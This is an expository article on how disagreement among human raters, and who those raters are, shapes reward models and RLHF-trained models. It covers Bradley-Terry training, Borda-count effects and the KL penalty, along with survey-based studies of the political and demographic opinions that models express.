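Raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to their background, such as how they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text except where the rater pointed the mouse, which let the researchers track what each person read. Raters often skipped the later parts of answers. Those who went back to an answer tended to agree more with others, while those who took longer or moved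 around the text more tended to agree less, perhaps because they were unsure.

Two people with the same background might therefore choose differently because only one of them read the answers to the end. Raters returned to the prompt in only about 26% of cases. Any clues about the user are in the prompt, so some raters may pay them little attention once they start comparing answers. But raters had usually read the prompt at the start, and the study did not test what they remembered of it.

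### Contested values and matters of style

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities of an answer from 0 to 100, and they agreed much more about some qualities than others. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across most of the scale. People who agree that answers should be helpful may still disagree about which answer is helpful. For example, a beginner and a specialist might both rate helpfulness at 90 but choose different explanations of the same thing.

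PRISM provides little evidence on how people differ in their taste for length or detail. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not influence the scores. Within that limit, participants gave somewhat higher scores to longer replies, replies with numbered points and replies that ended with a question. They gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The figures are averages across all participants, so they don't show whether, say, older and younger people reacted differently to numbered points. The YouGov survey doesn't help here either, since its answers were all two or three sentences long.

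A little evidence suggests that raters' backgrounds affect how they judge tone. In another part of POPQUORN, 506 people rated how polite emails were, and Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants tended to rate the same email as more polite than other groups did. Raters may also differ in how they judge the tone of a chatbot's answers, but the study did not include any.

Evidence about who prefers plainer answers is even less direct. Pei and Jurgens also gave 459 people short passages and asked them to highlight the answers to questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education, after adjustment for age, race and gender. People who find it harder to locate facts in a passage might also get less out of a dense answer and prefer a simpler one, so a pool of graduates might favor more demanding answers. The study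 did not test this, because participants did not choose between answers.

None of these studies compared how often raters with different levels of education choose the plainer of two equally correct answers, so the claim that educated raters shift a model toward complex writing is still a conjecture. There is, however, some direct evidence that groups of raters differ over safety and contested values.

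### Experts and laypeople

In DICES, experts and laypeople judged the same answers. A trust and safety specialist at Google labeled each of the 350 conversations as safe or unsafe, and five other specialists checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the specialist's label differed from the majority verdict of the lay raters for 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the specialist saw a problem and most lay raters did not, while the reverse happened in 4%.

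Some of this gap comes from using the majority verdict. If 45 of 104 lay raters agree with a specialist that a conversation is unsafe, the majority label can still be "safe". The specialists also write the guidelines for Google's raters, so they may have been applying the company's rules more strictly rather than noticing dangers that others had missed.

Knowing a company's safety rules is also a different kind of expertise from knowing physics or medicine. Subject experts may choose differently from laypeople because they notice more errors or because technical terms don't bother them. To find out which, a study would need both groups to judge the same explanations. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data doesn't allow this comparison because the company gave science prompts only to people with relevant degrees.

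## How one reward model combines raters who disagree

A layperson and a physicist may prefer different explanations of the same thing, but a standard reward model has no information about the raters, so it must give each explanation a single score. How these scores reflect the disagreement depends on the formula developers use in training.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score. The chance that a rater chooses answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the reward margin, which is the first score minus the second:

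P(rater chooses answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It turns a margin of 0 into a 50% chance, a margin of 1 into 73% and a margin of 2 into 88%. Negative margins work the same way in reverse, so −1 gives 27%.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each comparison in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

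loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))) ]

If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is only 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

Suppose 100 raters compare a plain and a detailed answer to the same prompt, and 70 choose the plain one. Raising the plain answer's margin reduces the loss on those 70 choices and increases it on the other 30. The slope of the average loss is the predicted chance of choosing the plain answer minus 0.70, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 70%. The margin is then log(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85.

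This derivation doesn't require the 100 raters to be alike. Perhaps they all found the choice hard and would each pick the plain answer 70% of the time. Or perhaps 70 of them always prefer plain answers and 30 never do. The learned margin is 0.85 in both cases. If the pool consists of several groups, the reward model learns from the average of their choices, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies:

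share choosing answer 1 = (weight of group A × its share) + (weight of group B × its share) + …

learned margin = log [ share / (1 − share) ]

The usual justification for the formula treats disagreement as error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumptions that each answer has one fixed true value and that each rater sees that value through a personal bias. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the standard fit thus treats differences between people as noise around a shared ranking. That is reasonable if the two answers give different boiling points for water, since the 30 dissenting raters are then wrong, but less so if the answers differ in how much they explain.

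### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the ratings but is not given to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and, if a developer mixes data from raters who had different instructions, the instructions each rater received.

Researchers tested the effect of mixed instructions using Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then used each model to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the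 time, the model trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined model 25%. On ordinary questions, however, the model trained on harmlessness picked the more helpful answer only half the time, no better than chance. The combined model had no information about which instruction raters had followed in each comparison, so it learned a compromise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that this training produces a reward model that ranks the possible answers to a prompt by their Borda count. Here, that means the share of raters' choices an answer wins against each other answer, averaged across those answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

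The reason is similar to the one for two answers. At the lowest loss, an answer's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins. (There is a small correction if the developer also penalizes large scores.) An answer with more total wins therefore needs a higher score, regardless of which opponents it beat.

When raters compare only two answers, the one most of them choose has the higher Borda count, but adding a third answer can reverse the order. For example, raters might compare a plain answer, a detailed one and one full of jargon. Sixty percent rank them in that order, while the other 40% put the detailed answer first, the jargon second and the plain answer last. The plain answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The detailed answer beats the plain one 40% of the time and the jargon 100% of the time, so its Borda count is the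 average, 0.7. The reward model scores the detailed answer about 0.3 higher than the plain one and predicts that 58% of raters would prefer it, when only 40% do.

This mismatch arises because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that minimizing the training loss recovers the exact percentages whenever some set of scores can reproduce them. Otherwise it gives the closest fit, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The developer's choice of which answers to show raters can therefore affect the ranking even if the raters and their tastes stay the same.

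Borda voting also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. In the example, the 60% could make the plain answer rank first by pretending to like the detailed one least. Paid raters who will never use the model have little reason to do this, but customers who give feedback on a product they use might try it.

### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Leaving it out saves the wealthier students a little time but could keep poorer students from attending.

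A made-up example shows how the majority can win here. Suppose each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes. Wealthier students, 80% of the raters, favor omitting the grant by a margin of 0.6, so they choose omission 65% of the time. The other 20% favor including it by a margin of 4 and choose omission only 2% of the time. Across the pool, omission wins 52% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score, even though the average of the raters' own margins favors inclusion by 0.32.

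The average of the margins may not be the right target. A large margin may mean that a rater cares a lot, or only that they read carefully and choose consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

This average cannot in general be worked out from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who always choose the answer they value more, and Gölz and colleagues prove it for raters who choose with some randomness and each make only one comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when the data contains no information about the annotators. Repeated choices by the same person would help, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using how long people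 take to choose. Some reward models record disagreement instead of reducing it to one score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, standard training ranks answers by their average value if raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Random carelessness might fit this description, but a shared habit of choosing plain answers for apparent beginners would not, because it favors one kind of answer.

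### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Users ask a chatbot what causes inflation. Some write like novices, and others use an economist's vocabulary. The chatbot can give a plain answer or a detailed one, and both are correct.

For the novice-sounding prompts, 80% of the raters are outsiders who picture a beginner and choose the plain answer 80% of the time. The other 20% resemble the person asking, and they choose the plain answer only 30% of the time. The data contains the average:

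(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.70

The plain answer wins 70% of these comparisons, so its learned margin is +0.85. For the expert-sounding prompts, it wins 40%, which gives a margin of log(0.40 / 0.60), or −0.41.

The next step is to train the policy. Developers usually aim for the highest average reward minus the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting version. This penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy writes each answer with a probability proportional to

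starting probability × e^(score / β)

With two possible answers, the optimal policy's ratio of plain to detailed answers is therefore the starting policy's ratio multiplied by e^(margin / β). Suppose the starting policy writes both equally often and β is 0.1. For novices, the margin divided by β is about 8.5, so the ratio is about 4,800 to 1 and the optimal policy gives them the plain answer 99.98% of the time. For experts, the ratio is about 0.017 to 1, so they get the plain answer 1.7% of the time.

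Raters chose the plain answer 70% of the time for one kind of user and 40% for the other, but the policy gave it almost always to the first and almost never to the second. A small β exaggerates the raters' preferences because training raises the odds in the ratings to the power of 1/β, here the tenth power. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a 51% majority among raters would be enough for the policy to produce the winning answer 98% of the time. If β were 1, a policy that started out evenly balanced would match the raters' shares exactly.

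Changing the mix of raters for the novice-sounding prompts gives the following results, still with β at 0.1.

| Raters who resemble the user | Comparisons won by the plain answer | Learned margin | Plain answers from the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 | 99.9999% |
| 20% | 70% | +0.85 | 99.98% |
| 40% | 60% | +0.41 | 98.3% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | −0.41 | 1.7% |
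| 100% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

If s is the proportion of raters who resemble the user, the plain answer wins 0.8 − 0.5s of comparisons. Once s exceeds 60%, the plain answer wins less than half, and the preference for novices reverses. The turning point is above 50% because raters who don't resemble the user choose more consistently than those who do.

Raising the proportion of such raters from 20% to 40% would barely change the answers novices receive, but raising it from 50% to 70% would cut the share of plain answers from 88% to 12%. So raters may still matter a great deal even if diversifying the pool has little effect on the trained model.

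### Why real training stops short of the optimum

The example assumes that the reward model distinguishes prompts that sound like a novice's from the others. If it did not, and the two kinds of prompt were equally common, it would learn from a combined share of 55%. The optimal policy would then write the plain answer about 88% of the time for everybody, so the same ratings would shift the default answer instead of making the answer depend on the user's persona.

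It also assumes enough ratings to measure each share accurately. Usually only one InstructGPT rater judged each comparison, and few prompts in any dataset are identical, so a real reward model has to estimate the share for one prompt from choices on others that seem similar. Gölz and colleagues leave this problem out of their analysis too. Like much of the theory, their analysis assumes the policy can reach the best mix of answers for each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to write in detail for experts may also make its answers to novices more detailed.

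A real starting policy will rarely be evenly balanced. If it wrote the plain answer to novices only 1% of the time, the optimal share in the example would still be 98%, because β is so small. With β at 1 and a starting share of 10%, the optimal share would be only 21%. If the starting share were zero, no reward could raise it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model is so lopsided that the trained model's answers don't reflect a minority's preference at all. It reports this in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. An answer with a small starting share may also become more common only slowly, since the policy has to write it before the reward model can score it.

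Developers also stop training well before the optimum. Demir and colleagues used a β of 0.001. At that value the formula would turn even a 51% majority into near certainty, but they trained for only 1,000 updates. Their method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also changes the size of the rewards. It samples 16 answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the spread. If half the answers were plain and half detailed, with no other differences, the adjusted scores would be about +1 and −1 whether the original margin was 0.85 or 0.05. But answers differ in many other ways, which may obscure a small margin. The percentages in the example indicate the direction in which training pushes the model, but they are a poor guide to how far it moves.

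Real models seem to move in this direction. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model but has the same optimum in theory. When they repeatedly asked it for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, it often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relationship. The wording still varied, so its output had not narrowed to a single best story.

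Strengthening the majority's choice can help. Slocum and colleagues point out that if raters disagree mostly through carelessness, it removes errors as a majority vote would. They note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's data is thought to be random. In the inflation example, the formula would give the same result if the 30% who chose the detailed answer for novices had clicked it by mistake.

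### Constant shifts and interactions

In the earlier example about sleep, a bonus for every answer to a beginner canceled out in training, while a preference for short answers to beginners did not. To tell the two apart in general, it helps to split a score into three parts:

score = value of the answer for any user + constant for this user + interaction between this user and this answer

The constant raises or lowers the score of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount. The interaction adds an amount that depends on both the user and the answer, such as a bonus for plain answers that applies only when the user is a novice.

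The constant has no effect at either stage of training. The reward model's loss contains only differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so the ratings do not determine the constant. In the optimal policy, the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Some developers remove the constant anyway by shifting the rewards to average zero for each prompt, and GRPO does this when it subtracts the group's average.

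Raw scores can therefore be misleading. Suppose that in the inflation example the reward model scores the plain and detailed answers 0.85 and 0 for novices, and 3.00 and 3.41 for experts. The plain answer's margins over the detailed one are still +0.85 and −0.41, so the optimal policy still gives experts the plain answer only 1.7% of the time. The plain answer scores far higher for experts than for novices because a constant is added to both of the experts' scores, so the difference doesn't indicate a preference for giving experts plain answers.

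Testing for an interaction requires scoring two answers under both prompts, then comparing the margin between the answers under one prompt with the margin under the other. If the margins are equal, the user changes both answers' scores by the same amount. Here the margins differ by about 1.3 points, and one is positive and the other negative, so the ranking reverses. The own-prompt bonus that Demir and colleagues found in Skywork is also an interaction.

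An interaction can also be too small to change the ranking. If the margins were +0.85 for novices and +0.41 for experts, then with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would give the plain answer to 99.98% of novices and 98.3% of experts, a difference few users would notice. With β at 1, the figures would be 70% and 60%. Stopping training early may also leave a visible gap between the two groups that further training would have closed.

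The result also depends on the two answers compared. The margin between two detailed answers might be the same for every user even if the reward model strongly favors plain answers for novices, so a test for simplification needs answers that differ in how simple they are. Scoring a single answer under two prompts is easier, but it measures only the sum of the constant and the interaction.

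## Whose opinions reward models and trained models express

Researchers can use opinion surveys to compare a language model with groups of people, because pollsters have already recorded how thousands of people answered the questions. They can ask the model a survey question, measure how likely it is to pick each option, and see which group's answers are most similar. If they do this before and after a developer trains the model on human feedback, they can also look for opinion drift, a change in which groups the model's answers resemble.

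### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 15 polls that Pew Research ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as guns, religion, privacy and driverless cars. Pew also recorded each respondent's age, income, party, religion and other traits, so the researchers could compare models' answers with those of 60 groups, including Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

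The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, which had only been through pretraining, and the developers had tuned the others with some form of human feedback. The researchers listed the answer options by letter and measured the probability that the model would continue with each letter, rather than having it write an answer. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. For some models, the listed letters had only about 30% of the probability on average, so most of what those models might have written was not an answer.

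The order of the options matters when comparing these probabilities with people's answers. One question asks how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence, with options that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group chooses "a great deal", a model that chooses "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that chooses "not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving all the answers by one option counts as a distance of 1. The score for each question is

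agreement = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. A model's overall agreement with a group is its average score across the questions.

Suppose a group splits 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 across the four options on guns, and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. With ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The first three totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the group and 0.9, 1 and 1 for the model, so the gaps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is 0.9, and the score is 1 − 0.9/3, or 0.70. The model and the group both favor the first option, but the score is 0.30 below a perfect match because the model puts 0.9 on that option and the group puts only 0.4.

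The next table adds a second group with the opposite opinions (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) and a second model that gives every option the same probability.

| Model | Agreement with the first group | Agreement with the second group | Agreement with both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (0.25 for each option) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Confident (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

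The model with no preference scores higher with both groups and gets a perfect score with the combined population. If training turned it into the confident model, it would agree less with everyone, including the first group. But it would be much closer to the first group than to the second, and researchers describe this kind of change as a shift toward a group.

### Before and after human feedback

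Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a tuned model, agreed less with the American public than the base model davinci did. Even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other about climate change.

The opinions of the base models from OpenAI and AI21 were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and a good education. But AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning does not always produce this shift.

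Part of the fall in agreement came from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time. To separate the model's certainty from its opinions, the researchers exaggerated each group's answers until nearly everyone in the group appeared to choose the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates. Training with a weak penalty can turn a modest majority into near certainty, as in the inflation example, but the survey results can't show that this happened here.

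The shift also varied by topic. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion, for example. The researchers then asked models to answer as a member of a particular group on 500 questions that often divide people. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but they still matched some groups better than others. Changing the order of the options or the wording of the instructions made little difference to which groups a model resembled.

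Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had university degrees. They add that this doesn't show that the raters caused the match, because OpenAI has not published the data or the list of raters behind its commercial models. Some of their other results also make it harder to blame the ratings:

- According to the paper's list of models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people had written. The shift appeared across OpenAI's tuned models, so it may not require a reward model. Contractors could still have influenced these models through the answers they wrote.
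- People aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers had low agreement with every model. The researchers suggest that such people are hard to recruit as raters. But the base models had no raters, so at least some of the problem began in pretraining.
- Muslims were among the religious groups that OpenAI's tuned models did not match well, though several of the InstructGPT raters were Bangladeshi. The raters' own religion is unknown, and they may have little in common with American Muslims, but a simple copying of raters' opinions would not predict this.

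### Opinions from other countries

OpinionQA covers only Americans. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models' answers with those of people in seven countries, using 245 questions from international surveys. They tested small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at several stages of training. They measured agreement using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities but ignores the order of the answer options.

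After tuning, the models moved toward American opinions relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more Llama 2 agreed with Americans than with people in each country. A negative number means it agreed with Americans less.

| Country compared with the United States | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
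| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models showed similar trends. There was no clear change relative to Germany or Australia, so the models seem to have moved toward Western opinions in general.

Human raters supplied the preference data for only one of the four finished chat models, Llama 2 Chat. For the other three, GPT-4 chose between the answers. A shift toward the United States therefore doesn't require American raters, although GPT-4 may have passed on the preferences of the people who rated its own answers. The researchers also compared models that others had already trained, so they could not change one part of the training at a time. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat that preceded preference training, so it is impossible to tell whether the shift came from the ratings or from the example answers.

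In another test, Ryan and colleagues could separate the effects of the two training stages. They gave models transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, and asked the models to guess the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before tuning, the models did about equally badly on all three. Training Mistral on example answers then raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for the Americans, 20.3 for the Nigerians and 15.2 for the Indians. Later training on preferences changed the results much less. This gap is in understanding rather than opinions, but it shows that models can come to serve some groups better than others before any ratings are used.

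The same paper describes a reward model whose opinions did not carry over to the language model trained with it. The researchers collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked only Morocco above the United States. Its average ranking had a correlation with Americans' ratings of countries in Gallup polls of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023, where 1 would mean the same order.

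The language model trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking. When countries were ranked by the probability each model assigned to the same answers, the trained model's ranking was similar to those of the other Mistral models, including the base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up during training. If no training prompt is about the best flag, the reward model never scores the language model's answer to that question. The comparison isn't perfect, because the probability of an answer also depends on how often a country's name appears in ordinary text. But a strong effect of the reward model should still have made the trained model's ranking differ from the others.

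### Political leaning in reward models

Researchers have studied political opinions more than any other kind. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as whether paid family leave should be required by law or decided by employers. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models.

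Human raters may not be the only cause either. The largest of the three, UltraRM, comes from the UltraFeedback project, which used GPT-4's ratings. The three models also differed in their data and training methods, so their size may not explain why some leaned further left than others.

GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and was instructed to keep each pair similar in style and length, but some pairs still differ in tone. In one, the left-leaning statement calls for public transportation to be accessible and affordable, while the right-leaning one calls for minimal investment in it. A reward model that gives higher scores to positive, helpful-sounding text might score the first statement higher for reasons unrelated to politics. The researchers checked samples of the statements and found no clearly inappropriate positions, but they acknowledge they can't rule out a systematic difference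 in style.

The lean depended heavily on the topic. On climate change, right-leaning statements scored about 1.37 points lower than left-leaning ones, after adding the estimate for that topic to the general one. On taxation, right-leaning statements scored about 0.13 points higher. A reward model that simply reproduced the views of left-wing raters should favor the right on taxes only if those raters did too.

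Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements instead of human preferences. The true statements included facts from Wikipedia, answers to science questions, corrections of common misconceptions and simple facts such as that orangutans are great apes. They removed the small amount of political content they found. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still favored left-leaning statements on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

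The cause is unclear. To test whether true statements and left-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as fewer negative words, the researchers trained a much simpler model that looked only at sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets. Another possibility is that the base models already associated truth with left-leaning positions, perhaps because some scientific subjects are politically divisive. Nobody had rated which statements they preferred, so a reward model can acquire a political lean without learning it from raters' political preferences. How much raters add to that lean is uncertain, because scores from separately trained reward models are not on the same scale.

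### Reward models that match different groups

Elle's study of seven public reward models seems to conflict with OpinionQA, although it used 493 of the same questions and a similar agreement score. The reward models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education. People earning less than $30,000 and people who supported neither major party also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with very strong political views ranked low.

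The seven models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42). The evidence that reward models favor less educated people and Southerners is therefore less consistent than the overall average suggests. Because there are only four regions, two models' rankings of them can also easily be similar or different by chance.

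The two studies measured different things:

| | Santurkar and colleagues | Elle |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Base models and tuned policies | Reward models |
| What the probabilities come from | The chance of each answer letter | A score for each answer |
| Closest groups | Base models: lower income, moderate. OpenAI's tuned models: liberal, high income, well educated | Southern, less formal education, lower income |

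A reward model produces scores instead of probabilities, so Elle had to convert them. The usual conversion, a softmax, gives each answer a share proportional to e^score. If four answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their shares are about 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same percentages if the policy starts out equally likely to give each answer and β, the weight on the penalty, is 1. If β is 0.1 instead, the policy gives the first answer 86% of the time. A reward model can therefore show only a mild preference in Elle's test and still train an overconfident policy.

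This could also affect which groups rank highest. A model that spreads its answers evenly agrees most with groups whose members are divided. Under the earlier scoring rule, it scores 0.95 with a group that splits 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but 0.83 with one that splits 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the reward models' scores were often close together, groups without strong shared opinions would rank high in every model, and people at the political extremes would rank low. That is roughly the pattern Elle found. The same effect might also help explain why the base models in OpinionQA were closest to moderates. Testing this possible explanation would require comparing each reward model with a model that has no preferences.

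The choice of models may also matter. In 2024, Elle tested small reward models, mostly from 2023, that several organizations had trained on different preference data, some of it rated by GPT-4. None was the private reward model behind text-davinci-003. The groups that the reward models matched best resemble those that OpenAI's base models matched, so the ratings may not have changed the opinions from pretraining very much.

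But differences between models can't explain everything, because both studies included UltraRM. It gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements in Fulay and colleagues' study, yet it was one of the seven models in Elle's study whose combined results favored Southerners and people with less schooling. Both findings can be true because Elle's survey covers much more than party politics, and many people in the South or without a degree hold left-leaning views on some of its questions. These results depend so much on the questions and the scoring that anyone claiming "reward models favor liberals" needs to specify which were used.

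The agreement scores varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM data, agreement with all participants ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a model from OpenAssistant. Elle argues that the order of the groups matters more, because training depends on differences between rewards. But training compares answers rather than groups, so two reward models could rank the 60 groups in the same order and still prefer different answers to many questions.

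### Stereotypes

Elle also tested whether reward models favor stereotypes about groups. One question in a dataset called BBQ describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled after a bomb exploded, then asks who planted it. The correct answer is that this is unknown, unless the question adds that the Christian confessed. The reward model scores each of the three answers, and the answer with the highest score counts as its choice.

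Beaver and a small OpenAssistant model tended to choose the stereotyped answer, and Beaver never chose "unknown". Two other OpenAssistant models tended to choose "unknown", sometimes even when the text gave the answer. UltraRM was among the most accurate. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

In a second dataset, StereoSet, the models chose between a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicted the stereotype, and one that made no sense. UltraRM preferred the stereotyped sentence, despite doing well on BBQ. Several smaller models chose the nonsensical sentence about as often as the others, which suggests that they performed the task too poorly for their choices to reveal a bias.

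The reward models didn't share a pattern, so these results don't suggest that raters in general reward a particular stereotype. They do show that a model can avoid stereotypes when a question has a correct answer but favor them when choosing the more natural sentence. Telling the reward models which group to represent did not reliably fix these problems or improve their agreement with that group.

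### Survey answers and written answers

Few users ask a chatbot to pick a letter from a list of opinions. A model might choose "a great deal" on the gun question but describe both sides when a user asks about gun control. Santurkar and colleagues raise this problem. Developers encourage tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but in OpinionQA these models assigned as little as 1% or 2% probability to the option to refuse. The multiple-choice format may therefore bring out opinions that users seldom see. Elle adds that studies of written answers also have problems, since models may refuse, give invalid answers or change their answer when the wording changes.

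Studies of longer text point in the same political direction. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes work by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who had models write in English about debated issues and found that the texts were closer to the positions of Democrats than of Republicans. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) mentions an earlier comparison of text written by language models with the language of members of the US Congress, which also found the models' text more similar to that of Democrats.

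According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people also overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, so the slant in a product may depend on the developer's instructions as well as on training.

This evidence makes it less likely that the political lean is only a product of multiple-choice questions. It doesn't address the other differences in OpinionQA, because none of these studies checked whether a model's written answers are closer to the opinions of wealthy or well-educated people.

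### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in OpinionQA are now several generations old, but more recent tests still find a lean to the left, with at least one exception. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages, and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39, with Claude at about 25. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The paper gives its score as −22.7 in one place and −7.8 in another, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero. Grok's answers also varied much more between scenarios than those of most other models. The scores changed little from one stage to the next, so the lean did not seem to fade as a conversation went on.

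*The Hidden Bias* (2025) tested models with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with an economic scale and a social one, and every model scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. The paper attributes this mainly to the text that models learn from, because models with different designs and training methods gave such similar results. That is plausible, but the models could also be alike because developers give their raters similar instructions or train on one another's data. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* reports that Tanise Ceron and colleagues examined some of the training text directly and found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in both the pretraining data and the data used afterward.

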